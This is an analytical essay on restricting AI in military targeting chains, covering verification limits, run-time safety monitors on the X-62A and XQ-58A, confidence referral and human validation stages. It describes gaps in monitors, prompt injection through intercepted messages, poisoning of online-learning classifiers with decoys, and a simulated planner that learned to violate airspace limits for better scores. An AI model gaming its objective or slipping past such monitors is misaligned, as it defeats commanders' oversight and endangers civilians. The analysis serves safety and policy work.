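The committee accepted partially autonomous lethal weapon systems. After assessing the situation, a commander may assign such a system to identify, classify, intercept and engage targets, within limits of space and time and under set conditions. Safeguards in the design must prevent failures and misuse, and keep commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and report on it.

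For example, a commander could send a munition to search a 10-by-10-kilometre square for two hours and destroy any rocket launcher it finds. The munition could choose its own route and attack a launcher without anyone approving that particular target. It could not add trucks to its targets, because only the chain of command may change targets during a mission. In an emergency, the command would have to be alerted and explicitly validate any new framework. The munition also could not give another weapon a mission outside the original framework without prior validation.

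This munition is an autonomous weapon system by the usual definition. The committee instead drew the line at the power to leave the framework, so its opinion would permit a chain with no validation stage before the individual strike.

The committee worried that a system learning during a mission might behave in unexpected ways if nobody controlled what it learned, and that it might acquire abilities that commanders had not planned for and soldiers had not trained to use. Its discussion suggests that machine learning should be "kept for off-line use", so that people retain control over the data and the changes. Under Guideline G9, which is less strict, someone need only clearly specify the conditions under which continuous learning during a mission can compute new tasks. The guideline doesn't set those conditions, so an official could satisfy it with very permissive ones.

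Other passages also allow some flexibility. The committee excluded decision-support software from this opinion, so it would not cover the example chain as long as an officer decided on each attack. The committee could not rule out exceptional cases in which commanders might accept a system that overrode its specifications. It also wanted risk analysis "with no a priori exclusion of scientific and technological advances". This is in tension with the 2019 strategy, under which a study could exclude a technique from a critical function, unless the technique is excluded only after the analysis. The committee did ask for extensive qualification of AI functions with a strong impact and little supervision.

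### Four grounds for a restriction

The case for restricting a technique depends on whether people can verify it, explain its results, predict its behaviour in new conditions and protect it from attack.

| Technique | Verify | Explain | Predict | Protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Yes, if there are few | Yes, if there are few | Mostly | Partly |
| Fixed neural network | Statistically | Partly | Poorly | Partly |
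| Neural network that learns online | Only until it changes | Partly | Very poorly | Poorly |
| Large language model or agent | For sampled tasks | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |

Rule-based programs are easy to understand only when they have few rules. A ranking program with 30 yes-or-no conditions has more than a billion possible combinations of answers. TR 5469 warns that even decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications. Predictability also helps the enemy, because a commander who learns that the software rejects anything within 300 metres of a hospital can hide a launcher there.

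Testers can verify a fixed neural network only as a matter of probability. To be 95% confident that the network wrongly flags no more than 0.05% of non-targets, they need it to classify about 6,000 independent test images of non-targets without a mistake. A network with an error rate of exactly 0.05% would have only a 5% chance of doing this. The result holds only for the conditions that the images represent.

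Recent evidence on the reliability of fixed networks is mixed. The hydrogen forecasts by Flehmig and colleagues came close to the precision of the sensors, but on one data set from a simple channel with well-understood physics. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that reliability is much harder to achieve on battlefields. A targeting model trained in forests could misidentify vehicles in a desert. Even a model trained on many landscapes could fail if developers tested it only in Europe, because repeatedly adjusting it to pass the European tests would make it worse elsewhere. These scenarios are plausible, but the paper gives no failure rates for fielded weapons.

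Explanations are less helpful than they seem. Software can highlight the part of an image that most influenced the label, and an officer who sees that the network relied on a shadow has good reason to reject the nomination. But TR 5469 acknowledges that a system can also give a clear and coherent but incorrect explanation of its decision. A persuasive explanation of a false nomination could make the officer more likely to approve it.

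Of the four techniques, online learning has the strongest case for restriction. A network that learns online keeps changing after it has been verified, so the verification no longer applies. If it changed once a day, testers would need those 6,000 images every day and would have to keep replacing them as the enemy and the season changed. The network would also need correct answers to learn from. Strikes may not provide them, so it might have to learn from the officer's approvals. Each time the officer wrongly approved a bus, the network would then learn to classify buses of that kind as launchers. An enemy could exploit this by setting out decoys for the network to learn from.

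Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to continue or answer a piece of writing, and an agent uses such a model to plan steps and operate other software. Armed forces are interested in these models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, an American system that Scale AI has demonstrated for command, targeting and the synthesis of reports. Language models have improved so quickly that low average accuracy is now a weak reason to exclude them. Their range of possible outputs is a stronger reason. A classifier can only choose from its list of labels, but an agent might write a report, query a database or send an order.

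*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measures for agents that could serve as evidence in a safety analysis, including how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. These are the right things to measure, but testers would need about 30,000 trial missions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent does something unsafe in fewer than one mission in 10,000.

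A ban on online learning would not stop a language model's behavior from changing. Even with fixed parameters, the model can behave differently because somebody has changed its instructions or because it has stored notes from earlier tasks. If it reads intercepted messages, an enemy can plant instructions in them. A useful restriction would have to cover the model's instructions, its stored notes, the sources it reads and the software tools it uses, as well as the model itself.

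### Objections to naming techniques

Critics of technique restrictions would rather set performance requirements and let developers choose the method. Such requirements reward better engineering and don't favor a bad rule-based system over a good neural network. Suppliers' bans on certain uses of their models, and campaigners' proposed bans on unpredictable weapons, also don't specify algorithms.

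But a performance requirement only works if someone can show that the system meets it. An online-learning classifier may meet the 0.05% limit at first and exceed it days later. The classes in TR 5469 address this problem because they depend on whether adequate methods of checking exist. A technique can move from Class III to Class II when engineers find such methods. Classifying techniques this way seems better than listing them by name, although somebody still has to decide which methods are adequate.

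Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. A military system would get extra oversight if it depended on machine learning that brings specific risks, such as misidentifying targets or drifting after deployment, and that learning contributed to decisions or advice on lethal force. The second condition would apply with or without human oversight, so the example chain would qualify even if an officer approved every attack. The researchers object to definitions based on extreme thresholds such as "full autonomy" because these exclude most systems that armed forces already have. The same objection could be made to the French committee's definition of the weapons it rejects.

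Lists of techniques also go out of date. The table in IEC 61508-3 mentions AI for correcting faults but not neural networks that recognise objects. EASA took 27 months to go from Issue 02 of its concept paper to proposed Issue 03, while weapons stay in service for decades. A review date on each restriction would help. Permissions should have one too, because researchers may discover a new way to deceive a technique that a ministry approved years earlier.

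The most serious objection is that a barred technique may make fewer mistakes than the permitted one. If a rule-based classifier wrongly flagged 4% of non-targets and a neural network only 2%, barring the network would raise false nominations in the example chain from 198 to 396 a day, and the additional errors could kill people the rule was meant to protect.

A network that makes fewer false nominations than rules do in tests may make more in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the network's rate rises from 2% in familiar conditions to 10% in unfamiliar ones, while the rules stay at 4% everywhere. The network then makes fewer false nominations overall only if less than a quarter of the objects come from unfamiliar conditions. Nobody knows before a war what that share will be. Good rules for recognising vehicles may not exist either, and the alternative is then a tired analyst who also makes errors.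 A ministry should therefore measure the alternative's error rate before it bars a technique. If the network does better in familiar conditions, the ministry can keep using it there and add a safety monitor, a simpler component that overrides the network elsewhere.

Armed forces also need to adapt quickly. If the enemy changes its camouflage every week, a classifier frozen last year may be useless. AI-enabled weapons have already been used in Ukraine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Ukrainian Saker Scout drone and the Russian Lancet, a munition that reportedly uses AI for autonomous targeting.

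Engineers can still update a classifier under a ban on online learning by collecting new images, retraining the network at a base, testing it and sending out the new version. A computer can run 6,000 test images in minutes, so most of the delay comes from collecting and labelling them. The restriction might delay an update by a few days, which matters in a war but is tolerable for a system that could otherwise learn to attack buses.

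A drone that has lost contact with its base and meets a new kind of jamming cannot wait a few days. G9 allows for such cases. The conditions it requires could let the drone learn a better way to navigate but not change what counts as a target, and could require it to return to the approved version after the mission.

### What a restriction leaves open

A technique restriction limits what software can do, but someone still has to choose the targets. Suppose a ministry bars learned AI from the nomination step, and officers instead write a rule that nominates any truck that stops at a suspected launch site twice in a week. Engineers can verify that the software applies the rule, and anyone can explain and predict the result. The software will nominate the truck that supplies the rocket crew, but also the baker's truck that stops next door every morning, unless someone who knows the street raises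 an objection.

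## Limits placed around an AI component

If a ministry can't verify a neural network well enough for a critical function, it can bar the network from that function or let it run within limits. A safety monitor, a simpler component that is checked separately, enforces those limits. Aviation engineers call this run time assurance.

F-16 pilots already fly with a monitor of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision avoidance system predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's response didn't depend on why the pilot had failed to pull up, so it could also supervise a neural network that nobody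 fully understands.

### How a safety monitor works

A monitor needs a limit, a fallback manoeuvre and a way to predict whether the fallback will still work. The prediction is necessary because a system can be within a limit now and be certain to break it a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can't stop in time. The safe region therefore includes only the states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits.

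Suppose an AI is flying a jet at 200 metres per second straight towards closed airspace, and the fallback is a level turn at a 60-degree bank. The radius of such a turn is V² / (g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is gravity and φ is the bank angle. Here it comes to about 2,350 metres, so the jet must start turning at least that far from the boundary. Each second, the process runs like this:

1. The AI proposes an action, such as flying straight on for another 200 metres.
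2. The monitor calculates where the jet would then be and whether the turn would still fit.
3. At 5,000 metres from the boundary, the turn would fit easily, so the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. At 2,500 metres, flying on would leave 2,300 metres, which is too little. The monitor rejects the command and flies the turn.
5. The AI gets control back when its proposals are safe again or, in some designs, only after the jet meets a further condition.

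A real monitor would add a margin for wind and for the time the jet takes to roll into the turn.

Engineers have to verify the turn, the boundary and the switching, but not the network, which greatly reduces the testing required. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Engineers also don't have to verify the monitor again whenever someone retrains the network, which removes part of the objection to frequent updates. The 2021 tutorial nevertheless says that developers should already have some confidence in the AI and that a monitor adds to it.

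### The X-62A flights

The US Air Force has used such limits to fly a fighter under machine-learned control. The Air Force Test Pilot School's X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16. AI agents piloted it in 12 flight tests in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Defense News (2024) counted 21 test flights between then and September 2023, when the jet also flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, Kohler reported for the Air Force in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* instead places all 21 flights before the dogfights.

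The agents had learned to fight in billions of simulations, which at first had no rules against overloading the airframe. The developers added those rules before the live flights, but they didn't rely on the agents to follow them. The jet's monitor, which dates from the 1990s, checks more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. When the jet approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The pilots aboard could also disconnect the AI. The test rules set further conditions for stopping a fight, including a minimum altitude. *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives that altitude as 10,000 feet.

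The pilots never had to take over during the flights or use the safety switch in the dogfights. Safety trips were probably rare, since each one hands the jet to a pilot, but Kohler doesn't say how many there were. The Air Force also classified the dogfight results.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the risk at each test point was "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". He attributed this to the safety trips and called the AI agents "completely unproven". The flights are therefore better evidence that the limits work than that the agents do. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that in April 2024 the school's commandant said an aircraft controlled by machine learning still had no pathway to flight certification.

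A safety trip is abrupt, and a fighter often needs to fly close to its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler monitor on the X-62A in September 2024. It mixes the pilot's command with the fallback:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

The weight λ is close to 0 deep inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its edge. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot tried to break through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a 4 g limit. The monitor enforced every limit except the 4 g limit, which the jet exceeded by fractions of a g because the monitor's model of the jet's control response was too simple.

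That small error points to a general weakness. The mathematical guarantee applies to a model of the aircraft, and this model treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind. The monitor had other drawbacks. It intervened well above the floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. No AI flew the jet in these tests, but *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* reports a 2024 simulation, using a model of the X-62A, in which a similar monitor supervised a neural network.

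Limits are harder to rely on when nobody is aboard. In July 2023 machine-learned agents flew the XQ-58A, a large drone, with automatic cut-offs, caps on each command and a remote pilot who could disable the agent. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, found these safeguards "effective but imperfect". The caps limited each command separately, so two permitted commands could still be dangerous together. The caps also didn't depend on earlier commands, so they couldn't stop an agent from swinging the drone back and forth in ever larger movements. The remote pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but that didn't always mean the agent was in control. The design was already fixed when these gaps were found, so the testers had to cover some of them with procedures.

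In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026) in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reported parallel tests of new safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. A pilot aboard can switch between human and AI control. The agency plans to use such jets to test several agents at once, to prepare for pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft.

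### Limits on the mission

A minimum altitude of 10,000 feet protects a jet but does little for people on the ground. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 study of civilian vehicles, notes that most monitors address hazards to the vehicle itself, such as collisions. It proposes also checking whether a command would take the vehicle into a restricted region or use up its remaining budget.

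An AI that nobody has told about a mission limit may break it routinely. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, a simulation study published in November 2026, an unconstrained learning program violated a limit in 1,325 of 3,000 test missions, or 44%. In 1,000 of these it entered closed airspace. The researchers hadn't penalised or blocked these entries, and the program learned to make them because routes through closed airspace scored slightly better than the open routes the programs found.

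For a weapon that searches for its own targets, commanders can limit where it goes, how long it searches, how often it attacks and what it attacks.

| Limit | What enforces it | What it bounds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A position sensor and a map | Which people and objects the weapon can reach | A bus is inside the area, or jamming falsifies the position |
| Duration | A clock | How much the scene can change after the commander assesses it | A bus arrives in the first minute |
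| Number of attacks | A counter | The total harm from a repeated error | The first attack hits a bus |
| Target type | The classifier | What the weapon attacks when it recognises objects correctly | The classifier labels a bus as a launcher |

The French ethics committee's opinion would allow a munition to search a 10-by-10-kilometre square for two hours. Suppose the square holds 200 civilian vehicles at the start and another 50 enter each hour. The munition could examine 300 vehicles, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of them would flag six. If traffic shrank in proportion to the area, a one-hour search of a square a quarter as large would examine about 62 vehicles and wrongly flag about one. A limit of one attack would cap wrong strikes at one in either case, but the munition might use that attack on a bus before it found a launcher.

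Limits on area, time and number are easy to enforce because a clock or a counter doesn't depend on the AI. A limit on target type does depend on it, because only the classifier can determine whether an object is a rocket launcher. If the classifier is wrong, the weapon can attack a bus while its software records full compliance. A commander who wants a limit independent of the AI has to replace the target type with something measurable, such as a radar signal that only the launcher's unit emits.

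Even the measurable limits need a fallback. If a munition's two-hour limit could expire during its final dive, the munition must either be able to turn away or disarm itself, or not start an attack it can't finish in time.

Commanders also need to know where to set an AI component's limits. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that this is harder than for conventional weapons, because testers can't anticipate all the conditions in which an AI-enabled weapon will operate. It recommends gradual deployment, in which armed forces first certify only some of a system's abilities and then permit riskier unsupervised tasks step by step. This seems sensible, although gradual deployment in peacetime may not expose the system to the conditions of the next war.

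### Referral by confidence

Limits on area and time apply equally to every object inside them, while referral by confidence sorts individual cases. The AI attaches a confidence score to each answer. The system acts or advises by itself when the score is above a threshold, and sends the other cases to a person. Referral can only help with the cases that reach that person, and how well they decide is a separate problem.

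The scores are useful if they are calibrated, which means that answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. But even with calibrated scores, some high-scoring answers are wrong. In the example chain, the classifier makes 293 nominations a day, of which 95 are correct. Suppose the chain sends nominations that score above 0.9 onward without an analyst's check. The second row of this table uses the earlier assumption that in snow the classifier finds 80 targets and wrongly flags 495 other objects. The split by score is hypothetical.

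| Conditions | Correct, above 0.9 | Wrong, above 0.9 | Share correct above 0.9 | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 81 | 9 | 90% | 203 |
| Snow | 60 | 90 | 40% | 425 |

In familiar conditions the scores are accurate, and the analyst has 203 cases to check instead of 293. Nine false nominations a day still bypass the analyst. If the analyst catches 90% of the false nominations they check, about 19 of the 189 referred ones also get through, for a total of 28. An analyst who checked all 293 cases with the same accuracy would let through about 20. Referral is therefore worthwhile only if the lighter workload improves the analyst's accuracy enough to make up the difference.

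Snow makes the high-confidence nominations much less accurate. Ninety false ones now bypass the analyst every day, with scores as high as before. A more careful analyst wouldn't help, because these cases never reach the screen. Raising the threshold would send some of them to the analyst, but the command would first have to notice the problem.

A classifier calculates its confidence score from the same learned parameters as its label, so both can be wrong at once. If a snow-covered bus resembles the launchers in the training images, the classifier can label it a launcher and give that label a high score.

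*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, tested the reliability of confidence scores, partly by giving image classifiers increasingly distorted pictures. The scores became less reliable as the distortion grew, whichever method produced them. Good calibration on familiar images was a poor guide to calibration on distorted ones. Combining several separately trained networks generally worked best, but the combined scores also became less reliable. Newer classifiers may do better, but good calibration in a summer test would still be weak evidence of good calibration in the first winter.

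### Formulas and judgements

The altitude floor in the X-62A tests can be written in one line as H − 18,700 ≥ 0, where H is the altitude in feet. An altimeter measures H, and engineers can use physics to predict how it will change and test whether the fallback keeps it high enough. People may disagree about where to set the floor, but once it is set, anyone can check whether the jet is above it.

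Nobody can write a similar formula for whether a person is a civilian, because the answer depends on who the person is and what they are doing, and a camera captures only part of that. A man carrying a tube may be a fighter with a launcher or a plumber with a pipe. It is also unlawful to attack a fighter who surrenders or is wounded and out of action. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, want testers to ask whether a recognition system can detect these conditions and assess the person's surroundings. They also warn that people may change their appearance and behaviour in response to such a system.

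Holding fire is a simple fallback for a strike, although it can leave soldiers exposed to an attack. The monitor, however, has no dependable test for when to use it. Engineers could add a second classifier to recognise civilians, but it would be about as hard to verify as the first and could make the same mistakes.

People can turn some of their judgements into measurable limits in advance, such as the 300-metre rule around hospitals. That rule protects patients as long as the map is correct, but it doesn't protect civilians elsewhere, such as passengers on a bus two kilometres away.

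## Where human validation is placed and what it requires

When a decision needs human judgement, designers have to choose where in the chain to require it, and they can require it at several points. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) describes CODE, an American project in which one person supervises a group of drones. On a search-and-destroy mission, the operator draws a box around the area to search, later confirms each target the drones propose, and then accepts or rejects the plan of attack.

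The example chain for air strikes can include all three approvals. Designers can also use a veto window, in which the chain proceeds unless someone stops it within a set time.

### Four kinds of validation

| Kind | Place in the example chain | Errors it can still correct | Errors it can't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task approval | Before the drone collects images | A search area full of civilians, or a classifier that nobody has tested in snow | A mistake about one particular vehicle |
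| Nomination approval | After nomination, before the choice of weapon | A bus labelled as a launcher, or a record that mixes up two vehicles | Missed targets, and changes after the approval |
| Attack approval | After the choice of weapon, before the order | A bad aim point, a low casualty estimate, or a bus that has just stopped beside the launcher | Missed targets, and most changes after the weapon's release |
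| Veto window | Between the chain's decision and the weapon's release | Whatever somebody notices in time | Everything that happens while nobody is watching |

Task approval covers every object at once, and it includes a choice that looks purely technical: the confidence score above which the classifier flags a vehicle. At the setting used so far, the classifier finds 95 of 100 targets and makes 198 false nominations a day. If a stricter setting found 90 targets and wrongly flagged 1% of other objects, false nominations would fall to 99 a day, but missed targets would double from 5 to 10. The officers at the end of the chain can't make this trade-off because they never see the missed targets.

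An analyst approves a nomination after deciding what an object is, and an officer later decides whether to approve an attack on it with a particular weapon. Hours may pass between the two approvals, long enough for a launcher to leave and a bus to park in its place. If the officer takes the analyst's approval as proof of what is there now, the attack approval adds very little to the check on the target's identity.

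A veto window falls short of the mandatory validation stage in the 2019 French strategy because nominations proceed when no one responds. If a broken data link or a distracted officer left 5% of the 293 daily nominations without a response, a veto window would let through about 15 nominations that a validation stage would stop, and about ten of them would be false.

### What a working stage needs

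An officer who has an approval button may still be unable to use it well. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a NATO symposium paper by the British defence researchers Boardman and McNeish, lists six dimensions of human control, all of them matters of degree. The person needs a free choice among the possible courses of action, some means of changing what the system does, and time to use those means. The person also needs to understand the situation and the system, and to be able to predict what the system will do.

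The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit that turns similar ideas into working practices. Researchers in Denmark wrote it with 49 outside specialists. Both works are based on expert judgement rather than on trials measuring how many errors were prevented.

Above all, validation requires evidence that doesn't come from the machine's own conclusion. An officer who sees only the cropped picture, the label and the score can do little but agree. The toolkit recommends cross-checking outputs against other intelligence sources and using interfaces that show which data points led the system to a target. For the bus, useful evidence would be the original video from before the classifier drew its box, or a report from someone who knows the road.

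The toolkit also suggests adding a second reviewer, which helps only if the two reviewers can make different mistakes. If each misses one false nomination in ten and their mistakes are independent, only about 2 of the 198 get past both. If the same blurred pictures mislead both reviewers, about 20 still get through, as many as with one reviewer.

Well-meaning designers can also weaken the evidence. Davidovic points out that developers test these systems together with their operators, and when the combination performs badly, they often change the display or the training until operators agree with the right answer. She imagines a system that identifies targets correctly, but that testers distrust whenever a target is next to something that resembles a school bus. Removing the misleading object from the screen makes the testers more accurate, but it would also hide a real school bus from an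 officer a year later. Tests should therefore include cases where the machine is wrong and measure how often operators reject its answer.

Those tests can also determine how much time the validation stage must allow. If 19 out of 20 trained officers find a planted error within four minutes, a 30-second limit is indefensible, however fast the operation is moving.

People who validate AI outputs need to understand the software and know how to do the task without it, since an analyst who has never identified a vehicle unaided has no basis for overruling a classifier. France's Defence Ethics Committee, in its 2025 opinion, *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, recommends that soldiers be trained to notice when an AI function is degraded, polluted or inadequate, and that they keep learning to do their jobs without AI.

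The committee says an operator or commander must be able to decide against the machine's result based on experience, intuition or a conversation with the team, and it considers doubt about the result legitimate. A commander who is in doubt should carry out further checks if possible. A command can easily undermine this authority to refuse by counting refusals as delays on an officer's record, or by requiring written justification for refusals but not for approvals.

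The chain also needs a default action for when nobody answers a validation request. For a strike on a parked vehicle, the safe default is to hold fire and ask again later. The chain should record what the officer saw, how long the check took and what the officer decided. The AutoPractices toolkit recommends logging the targeting process, with stricter documentation for riskier systems. Logs can reveal problems that individual approvals don't, such as an officer approving 290 of 293 nominations after a few seconds each.

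### A design for a robot in a tunnel

NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (December 2025) distinguishes control in real time from control that people set in advance. The distinction matters in one of its scenarios, which involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel, because radio signals fade underground and the operator may lose contact just when the robot meets someone.

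The table gives a hypothetical design for such a robot, with a validation stage at each critical decision point.

| Decision point | What the person approves | Evidence | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | The section to search, a time limit, and whether the robot may carry ammunition | Recent intelligence on who is inside | The robot stays out |
| Before radio contact ends | Going further without contact, with the weapon locked | Live video, a map and the battery level | The robot waits, then returns |
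| On meeting a person | Whether the person is a fighter who may lawfully be attacked | Video, sound and any response to a spoken warning | The robot holds fire and backs away |
| Before firing | This shot | A fresh view that shows who else is there | The weapon stays locked |

Neither of the last two points works without a connection. The army can lay a cable or a line of radio relays behind the robot, or it can restrict the robot to scouting once it passes a certain bend. If it instead lets the robot fire out of contact, the approval at the entrance becomes the only validation, and the commander who gave it could not have known who was around the corner.

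When the robot in this scenario is alone, the worst result of holding fire is usually the loss of the robot. But soldiers following ten metres behind could die if it does not fire. The same robot may therefore need a different design for a different mission.

Boardman and McNeish offer sample requirements that engineers could adapt for each decision point. One requires the system to give trained people "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, make a decision and carry it out. Each project must replace the bracketed text with a value and then test it with users. For the shot in the tunnel, a team might require that the operator have at least 20 seconds of uninterrupted video before the firing button becomes active. Testers could then check whether operators in a mock tunnel can distinguish fighters from civilians in that time.

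### Staffing 293 nominations a day

The time each check takes determines how many people a stage needs. At 20 seconds each, 293 nominations take about 1.6 hours, which one person could do in a morning. At ten minutes each, they take about 49 hours, which would require seven people each working an eight-hour shift.

In 20 seconds an officer can look at the picture and read the label. With ten minutes, the officer can also replay the video, look at older images of the site, check the list of protected places and phone somebody. The 1.6-hour version, which allows 20 seconds per check, therefore provides much less independent evidence, although an organisation chart would show both as human validation.

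Seven people are barely enough to check every nomination. Divided over three shifts, they leave two shifts with only two people each. Two people can make 96 ten-minute checks in eight hours, while about 98 nominations arrive. Nine people, three to a shift, would have some slack on ordinary days. But if a drone's pass over a town produced 60 nominations in an hour, three people could check only 18 in that time. The last nomination would wait more than two hours, and many vehicles would have moved by then.

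The command can save work by checking in two rounds. If a 20-second look is enough to throw out 150 obvious mistakes, such as rocks and wrecks, the remaining 143 nominations take about 24 hours at ten minutes each. The whole job then takes about 25 hours and needs four people. With the stricter classifier setting, four people could also check the resulting 189 nominations a day at ten minutes each, but the chain would miss five more targets.

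Checking earlier in the chain also needs seven people, in this case because a 20-second look at each of the 10,000 classified objects takes about 56 hours. But this check could find some of the five missed targets, which no later stage can do.

Published accounts suggest that 293 nominations a day may be low. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a US Army War College article, opens with a scene in which a Ukrainian intelligence officer's system has tagged thousands of targets earlier that day. The scene is not a measurement, and a tag is not necessarily a nomination. Still, checking just 2,000 tags for ten minutes each would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

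Planning tools can be even faster. Major General Robert Claude said in September 2025 that software in a US Air Force experiment called DASH-2 had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people had needed about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans were workable, so somebody had to read them. At two minutes each, reading all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three.

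### Early or late approval

A final human check may come too late even when it is well staffed. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, software has already made important decisions about positioning forces and ranking targets, so the person can choose only among the remaining options.

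Suppose the software in the example chain sends both drones to the north of a town because that is where the last launcher was. All the day's nominations then come from the north. The officer can refuse every one, but can't choose to investigate the south because there are no images of it. Even with unlimited time, this officer scores badly on Boardman and McNeish's first dimension, the freedom to choose among all possible courses of action. The AutoPractices toolkit gives a similar warning about senior leaders, who may believe they have more control than earlier decisions have left them.

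Annett and Giordano also reject requiring human approval at every step, because it would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They want engineers to build the commander's intent into the software instead, as constraints and weights. Their model, SYNTHComm, represents a system's behaviour as a spectrum of slow and fast components. The slow components, such as the mission and the rules of engagement, should rarely change, while the fast ones are reactions to events. A weighting function preserves the slow components and strengthens or weakens the fast ones.

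The difficult part of the sound engineer's equaliser model is choosing the weights. "Avoid harming civilians" is a slow component, and someone still has to specify how it applies to a vehicle with a 0.7 chance of being a launcher. The proposal has no trial results yet. It also does not necessarily remove later checks. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop*, which presents the same model, includes mandatory human involvement among its mechanisms and warns against passive oversight.

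Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers a late human override the least reliable safeguard in combat. His example is a white van that intelligence has loosely linked to a threat. Any particular white van may be harmless, and soldiers judge it by its movements, its timing and how close it is to known dangers. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

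He also argues that the balance between missed threats and harmed civilians should reflect doctrine and law rather than the judgment of each officer under fire. He is right. Two officers on consecutive shifts should not apply different standards to the same van, and the classifier's threshold sets much of the balance before either comes on duty.

The usual objection to approval in advance is that nobody can foresee the facts at the time of attack. A commander can approve an area, a casualty limit and a target type, such as white vans, on Monday without knowing that a school will hire white vans on Tuesday. Boardman and McNeish accept control in advance where live supervision is impossible, provided planners account for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that could arise, but even a long list of contingencies will have gaps.

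Santoro replies that if a situation is too strange for a model trained on extensive data, there is no reason to expect one exhausted operator to handle it better. This is persuasive only when the operator has no information to add. A telephone call from the school gives an officer a fact that was in no training set, and the officer needs no special insight to act on it. Santoro limits his claim to operators who are under extreme time pressure and have no more information than the system. Many strikes don't meet those conditions. For example, if a launcher has been parked under a bridge since morning, there is plenty of time for a telephone call.

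Checking again just before an attack can protect people whom even the best planning could not have taken into account. If civilian vehicles pass a launcher at random, six times an hour on average, the chance that one passes in the minute after a check is about 10%, and one is practically certain to pass within two hours. Davidovic doubts that there is a moral difference between picking one target and describing a class of targets on equally good data, but the data doesn't stay equally good as time passes.

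A late human check is worth including when it adds newer or separate information and there is time to use it. Early approval is the better stage for setting thresholds, areas and priorities. Neither can replace the other, but if a command has time for only one ten-minute conversation a day about its targets, it should probably discuss the classifier's threshold.

Santoro would also have people in the field watch for drift in the pattern of engagements. They could notice, for example, that false nominations had risen sharply since the first snowfall. This monitoring is useful, but by the time a pattern is visible, some mistaken strikes have already hit people.

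### Missile defence and nuclear launch

Missile defence is the clearest case for approving tasks in advance. A missile that appears 24 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 80 seconds. If ten arrive together and an officer spends ten seconds checking each, the checks take 100 seconds, 20 seconds longer than the officer has. If the missiles fly at 900 metres per second, the officer has less than 27 seconds to check all ten.

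The Aegis system on American warships can search for, track and engage more than 100 targets at once. According to Davidovic, it has four levels of autonomy, and the commander sets the level for each kind of threat in advance, depending on where the ship is. A commander could require approval before the system fires at slow aircraft near a civilian air route, but let it fire by itself at fast, low objects on the open sea.

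This works better than it would for air strikes on vehicles, because radar can measure speed and altitude, which are enough to distinguish an airliner at 10,000 metres from a sea-skimming missile without a neural network. Holding fire also isn't a safe default here, because the crew may die if nobody answers. The argument for automatic missile defence depends on those 80 seconds, so it doesn't justify automatic attacks on parked trucks.

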